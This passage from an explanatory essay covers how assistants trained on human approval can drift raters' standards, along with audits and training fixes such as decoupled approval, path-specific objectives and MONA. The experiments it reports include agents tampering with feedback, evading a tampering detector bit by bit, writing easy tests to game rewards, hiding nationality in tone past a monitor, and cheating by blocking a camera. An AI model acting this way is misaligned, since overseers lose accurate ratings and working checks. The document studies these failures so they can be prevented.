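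Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws two distinctions that help with such a list. The first is between what a learned system does and how designers present it, such as how it frames options or asks for input. Both can change a rater, but the designers are directly responsible for the presentation. The second is between factual error and moral disagreement. They argue that a system should not make people's beliefs less accurate, but that rule does not determine which values people should hold.

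Some judgements need more protection than others. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if its desired state is hard for designers to specify and deliberate interference could easily do harm. Political beliefs are one of their examples. A rater's belief about a tax rate is less delicate, because the company can look up the rate.

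The list takes time to write and will probably cause arguments. It can leave out changes nobody foresaw, and it gives whoever writes it some power over what other people may come to think. Raters and users should therefore have a say in it.

### Keep a reference set and a panel outside the loop

The reference set is a sample of the assistant's early answers, which the company saves along with the raters' original verdicts. The panel is a group of people who have similar backgrounds to the raters but who don't use the assistant or rate its new versions for training.

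A hypothetical audit shows how the two work together. In January the raters approve 60% of the assistant's answers, and the company saves a random sample of all the answers from that month. By June the raters approve 75% of the assistant's answers to similar questions. They also re-rate the January sample, undated and mixed with new answers, and approve 68% of it.

| Judges (invented figures) | January answers | June answers |
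|---|---|---|
| Raters in January | 60% | Impossible to observe |
| Raters in June | 68% | 75% |
| Outside panel in June | 60% | 63% |

The saved answers have not changed, so their 8-point rise comes from the raters. If the raters have become equally lenient towards new answers, 15 − 8 = 7 points remain. The company can attribute at most those 7 points to better answers, because some may come from answers that are only more convincing.

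But the raters may have become more lenient mainly towards the kind of answer the assistant writes now, which is rare in the January sample. Testing this directly would require January's raters to judge June's answers, so the company uses the panel in their place. The panel approves 60% of the January answers, just as the raters originally did, but only 63% of the June answers. By the panel's standard the assistant has improved by 3 points, which suggests that the raters' leniency grew by 8 points for old answers and 12 for new ones. If the panel had approved 67% of the June answers, it would have been reasonable to assume that leniency grew equally for both.

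The difference between 7 points and 3 could easily be chance. If the raters and the panel judged separate samples, the company would need about 2,200 verdicts from each group on each set of answers for a 4-point gap to be twice its standard error. It could use fewer verdicts if both groups judged the same answers.

The panel may also be wrong, because raters who have spent six months on tax questions may recognise a good answer that a newcomer would miss. The company can test this by including questions with known answers and checking whether the raters' extra approvals go to correct answers or to mistakes. Practice can also make raters stricter. If in June they approved only 55% of the January sample, the 15-point rise would understate the improvement.

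Panels cost money, and their members may use similar assistants at home. The reference set also goes out of date as the law changes, and raters may remember its answers, so the company should use a part of it they haven't seen for each audit.

### Limit how fast and how far the system updates

Slower updates give the company time to notice drift before the next version builds on it. They can also make a system easier to learn, as the cursor experiments showed.

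Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system moves people's preferences away from where a baseline system would have left them. Their formula has a budget for the whole period and a cap at each step. They intend the cap to limit speed, but it applies to the distance from the baseline, so it also forbids a large change that took years. The budget sums that distance over every step, so someone who moves by 0.1 once and stays there for 100 steps uses 10 units of the budget. A company would do better to set separate caps on the change since the last update and the change since the start. It needs both, because a limit of 1 point per update still allows 20 points over 20 updates.

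Slow updating has a price when people have good reason to change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a world in which the values that serve people best drift at a steady speed v. People move towards those values at a rate w. An assistant updates its picture of a person's values at a rate λ, and pulls the person back towards that picture with strength α. The person's values then trail behind the best ones by

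lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the default settings of w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1, the lag is 40v, twice what it would be without the assistant. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, the lag rises to 220v.

In the model, people stop using an assistant when its picture of them no longer fits. But the gap between person and picture is only v/λ, so at a drift of 0.002 per step and the default settings, people would keep using the assistant 99.8% of the time, even though they and the assistant had both fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

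The model uses no human data. It also assumes that an assistant can only pull people towards their past, so it can't represent one that helps them learn. But it gives a reason to limit a system's influence as well as its speed, since a slow system does little harm if its influence, α, is small.

### Remove the reward for influencing the judge

Speed limits don't remove the machine's incentive, whose source depends on whose evaluation the machine is optimized to satisfy. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues model actions that can change both the world and how a person evaluates it. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and values seeing the first one at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he then values each further one at +100. The table shows how eight objectives would score a system for showing Bob three conspiracy theories, with doing nothing scored at 0.

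| Whose evaluation counts | Score for three showings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment (real-time reward) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Can reward changing him |
| Bob's at the end (final reward) | 300 | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
| Bob's at the start (initial reward) | −300 | Can lock in his first preferences |
| Bob's as it would have developed without the system (natural shifts) | −300 | Gives no credit for helping him develop further |
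| Bob's at each moment, but the system must not alter how he develops (constrained real-time reward) | Forbidden | Often allows only inaction |
| Bob's at the current step only (myopic reward) | −100 for the first, so it stops | Still rewards clickbait |
| One that the designer considers correct (privileged reward) | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must find it no worse than inaction (ParetoUD) | Forbidden | Often allows only inaction |

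Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary training on human approval to the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Using Bob's initial evaluation instead protects him only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the best course for the system under that objective is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he changes his mind. Collecting fresh ratings might not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same while he remained a believer.

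#### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and learns from what the person does.

Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to a person wanting tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking subtracts 0.1. Guessing has an expected value of 0 and asking has 0.9, so the machine asks. It gains nothing by talking a coffee drinker into saying "tea", because its reward depends on what the person wants, whereas a machine that trains on stated approval would gain by influencing what the person says.

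The protection depends on treating the person's goal as fixed. If the machine has only tea and can make the person want it, changing the person's preference turns −1 into 1. Anyone designing an assistance game that allowed for such changes would face the same choice between objectives as Bob's designers.

These games are also hard to solve. People may choose actions partly to teach the machine, which has to take this into account when interpreting them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that the full calculation is still too demanding to run while a robot is working, and looks for strategies that are quick enough. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach to a setting with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

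When there are several overseers, they may misrepresent what they want, because impossibility theorems about voting apply, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. For example, an overseer who prefers slightly shorter answers might demand one-line answers to move the compromise closer to what they want. Fickinger and colleagues study whether people exaggerate less when they have to accept the results of the choices they use to demonstrate their preferences.

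#### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action a machine takes from the action the overseer rates. At each step, the machine draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and submits the other for approval, and it learns only about the one it submitted.

Suppose a machine can either help, which the overseer rates 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next recorded rating. Under ordinary training, the recorded rating is 1 for helping and 10 for pressing. Under decoupled approval, a machine that presses half the time receives an average bonus of 5 whichever action the overseer rates. Helping then averages 6 and pressing 5, and this difference of 1 would remain however large the bonus was.

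Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, so the agent could tamper with the feedback by moving the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling (two algorithms) | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
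| Decoupled approval (the same two) | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time. This is a good reason not to rely on penalties for the manipulation an overseer notices. The approval in the experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the results do not show how well decoupling would work with fallible people.

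The method also assumes that tampering raises every rating equally, much as the simple audit assumes equal drift. Suppose instead that pressing the button raises only the rating of pressing. If the machine presses with probability p, pressing gets an average rating of 10p when the machine asks about it, and training favours pressing once p exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method could still work while such actions are rare, but have not proved it.

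A rater has to read an assistant's answer to judge it, and a persuasive answer may raise its own rating without raising the ratings of other answers. Decoupling would help if the assistant made raters more generous toward all answers, but not if its answers sounded better than they were.

#### Leaving out the route through people's preferences

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, exclude any reward a machine gains by changing something delicate. The designer predicts how the delicate part would develop under some default behaviour, then scores each action as if that prediction had come true.

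In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1. The short path is worth 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and collects 10. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to the change even though it has no incentive to cause it.

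For the finance assistant, this would mean scoring new answers by the standards the raters would have had if they had used a baseline assistant. The company can't observe those standards, but it could train on the outside panel's ratings as a rough substitute.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. It slowed the drift in readers' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but the drift continued because the simulated readers came to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if accidental harm is unlikely. Designers also have to predict what would have happened under the default behaviour, and they cannot learn this from experiments alone when effects run over several steps.

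#### Short horizons and far-sighted approval

A machine can also influence a judge now to get better ratings later. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the reward for doing so. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the later rewards it leads to, while MONA credits it only with the immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The machine can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step makes sense.

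In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass, and its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, the model did about as well as was possible without using nationality.

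The forecast must not depend on what happens next. When the researchers replaced the forecast with the result a frozen copy of the model got by finishing the task, the model learned to pass nationality to the copy.

In a third experiment, an agent could cheat by blocking a camera and then scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect forecast with one learned from examples. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might improve it or bring the cheating back.

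MONA reduces performance when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. Its developers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. In early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They also say it can't prevent sycophancy within a single answer. MONA would stop rewarding an assistant for winning a rater's favor today to get a better score tomorrow, but the assistant could still raise its score by making today's answer sound right. A company could also undo the protection against long-term influence by choosing between versions of the assistant according to their ratings over several months.

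### Probe at random

The company could keep a randomly chosen tenth of its raters on the January version. By June these raters would have had as much practice as the others but would not have seen the newer answers. If their approval of the January sample rose by 5 points while everyone else's rose by 8, about 3 points would be due to seeing the newer versions. The other 5 would come from practice, fatigue or something else that affects both groups.

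It could also insert answers with known errors at random moments, to check whether raters still catch them after reading the assistant's explanation.

Random probes take raters' time and leave some people with an outdated assistant. They can also fail if raters or the assistant recognise them and behave more carefully than usual, so they should look like ordinary work.

### Stop and compare at intervals

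Some influence fades quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking with an AI assistant for at most ten minutes shifted people's reported values towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with AI that they did not interact with. The assistant did not name any values or argue for a side. The shift had receded by the next task.

But in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), changes in moral judgement persisted for 14 days. That chatbot was trying to make people stricter or more lenient, which may explain the difference. So a short pause may not restore a rater's earlier standards.

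The company should ask raters to judge part of the reference set right after using the assistant and another part after a break. A difference between the two sets of judgments would suggest temporary influence, which still matters because ratings given before it fades go into the training data. If there is no difference, the raters may be unaffected or may have changed permanently, and the January verdicts can help tell which.

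Managers will be tempted to explain away a bad result because acting on it would delay the release. They should decide beforehand what result would block a release, so that users' approval can't outweigh a warning, as it did before the GPT-4o update.

### The case for letting judgements change

People should be able to learn from a machine and change their minds. Suppose the assistant convinces a rater that a popular savings tip is bad advice. If the company treats the rater's January opinion as correct, it will train the assistant to keep giving the tip. Tomašev and colleagues also cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform people, so holding someone to their current values may keep them from such experiences. Kanwal and Tran add that schools and public health programmes shape preferences on purpose, and that many people consider this legitimate.

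The company can answer that its raters are still free to change their minds, and that it only delays applying their new standards to the assistant. A rater could explain the problem with the savings tip to the panel, and the company could revise the reference set if the panel agreed. It is reasonable to ask an overseer for this explanation, because their judgement affects everyone who uses the assistant, though it would be intrusive to ask a private user for one. But people will receive the bad tip in the meantime, and a panel without the rater's experience may reject a real improvement.

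Another possible test is whether people endorse the change. Kanwal and Tran judge this from the person's final preferences, but Bob the believer would probably approve of his own conversion. They therefore combine the test with limits on influence and false beliefs. Requiring approval beforehand as well would rule out Bob's conversion, but it would also rule out changes that someone would resist now and be glad of later, such as overcoming an addiction. Kanwal and Tran accept that intervention may be justified in such cases.

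Even if someone approves every change both before and after it happens, a system could lead them through ten small changes to views they would have rejected at the start. The company would have to ask about the whole series of changes as well as each one, and people may not be able to judge a series whose end they can't yet imagine.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves. This gives no single self a veto, but somebody has to choose the weights. A machine that can influence who the person becomes could also raise the weighted total by making that future self easy to please.

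For oversight, examining how the change happened is more practical. The company can check whether the assistant's reasons were true, whether the rater could verify or reject them, and whether training rewarded the assistant for persuading the rater. These checks are imperfect, because a selection of true facts can mislead, and an assistant may benefit from giving someone a good reason. People will still have to decide difficult cases. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about this, since people generally help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

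### Where the comparison with neural interfaces breaks down

In the cursor task, the experimenters know where the target is, so they can measure a miss without asking the user. Clinicians can time a Parkinson's patient's walk or count falls, whether or not the patient is pleased with the stimulator. They can cap the current in milliamps, but there is no agreed unit for how much an AI assistant's answer influences its reader. Stimulation that affects mood is more like the assistant's case, because much of the evidence that it works comes from the feelings it changes.

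Some of an assistant's work can be checked independently. A program can test code, and an accountant can verify a tax calculation. For such work, the company should train and audit the assistant against the check and use approval only for what the check doesn't cover. It can also use these tasks to find raters who are easily misled, although someone good at spotting arithmetic errors may still be a poor judge of tact.

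No such check exists for whether a letter of condolence is kind. The reference set can show that the raters have changed their minds about what counts as kind, and the panel can show that other people disagree with them. More ratings would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not show which group was right.
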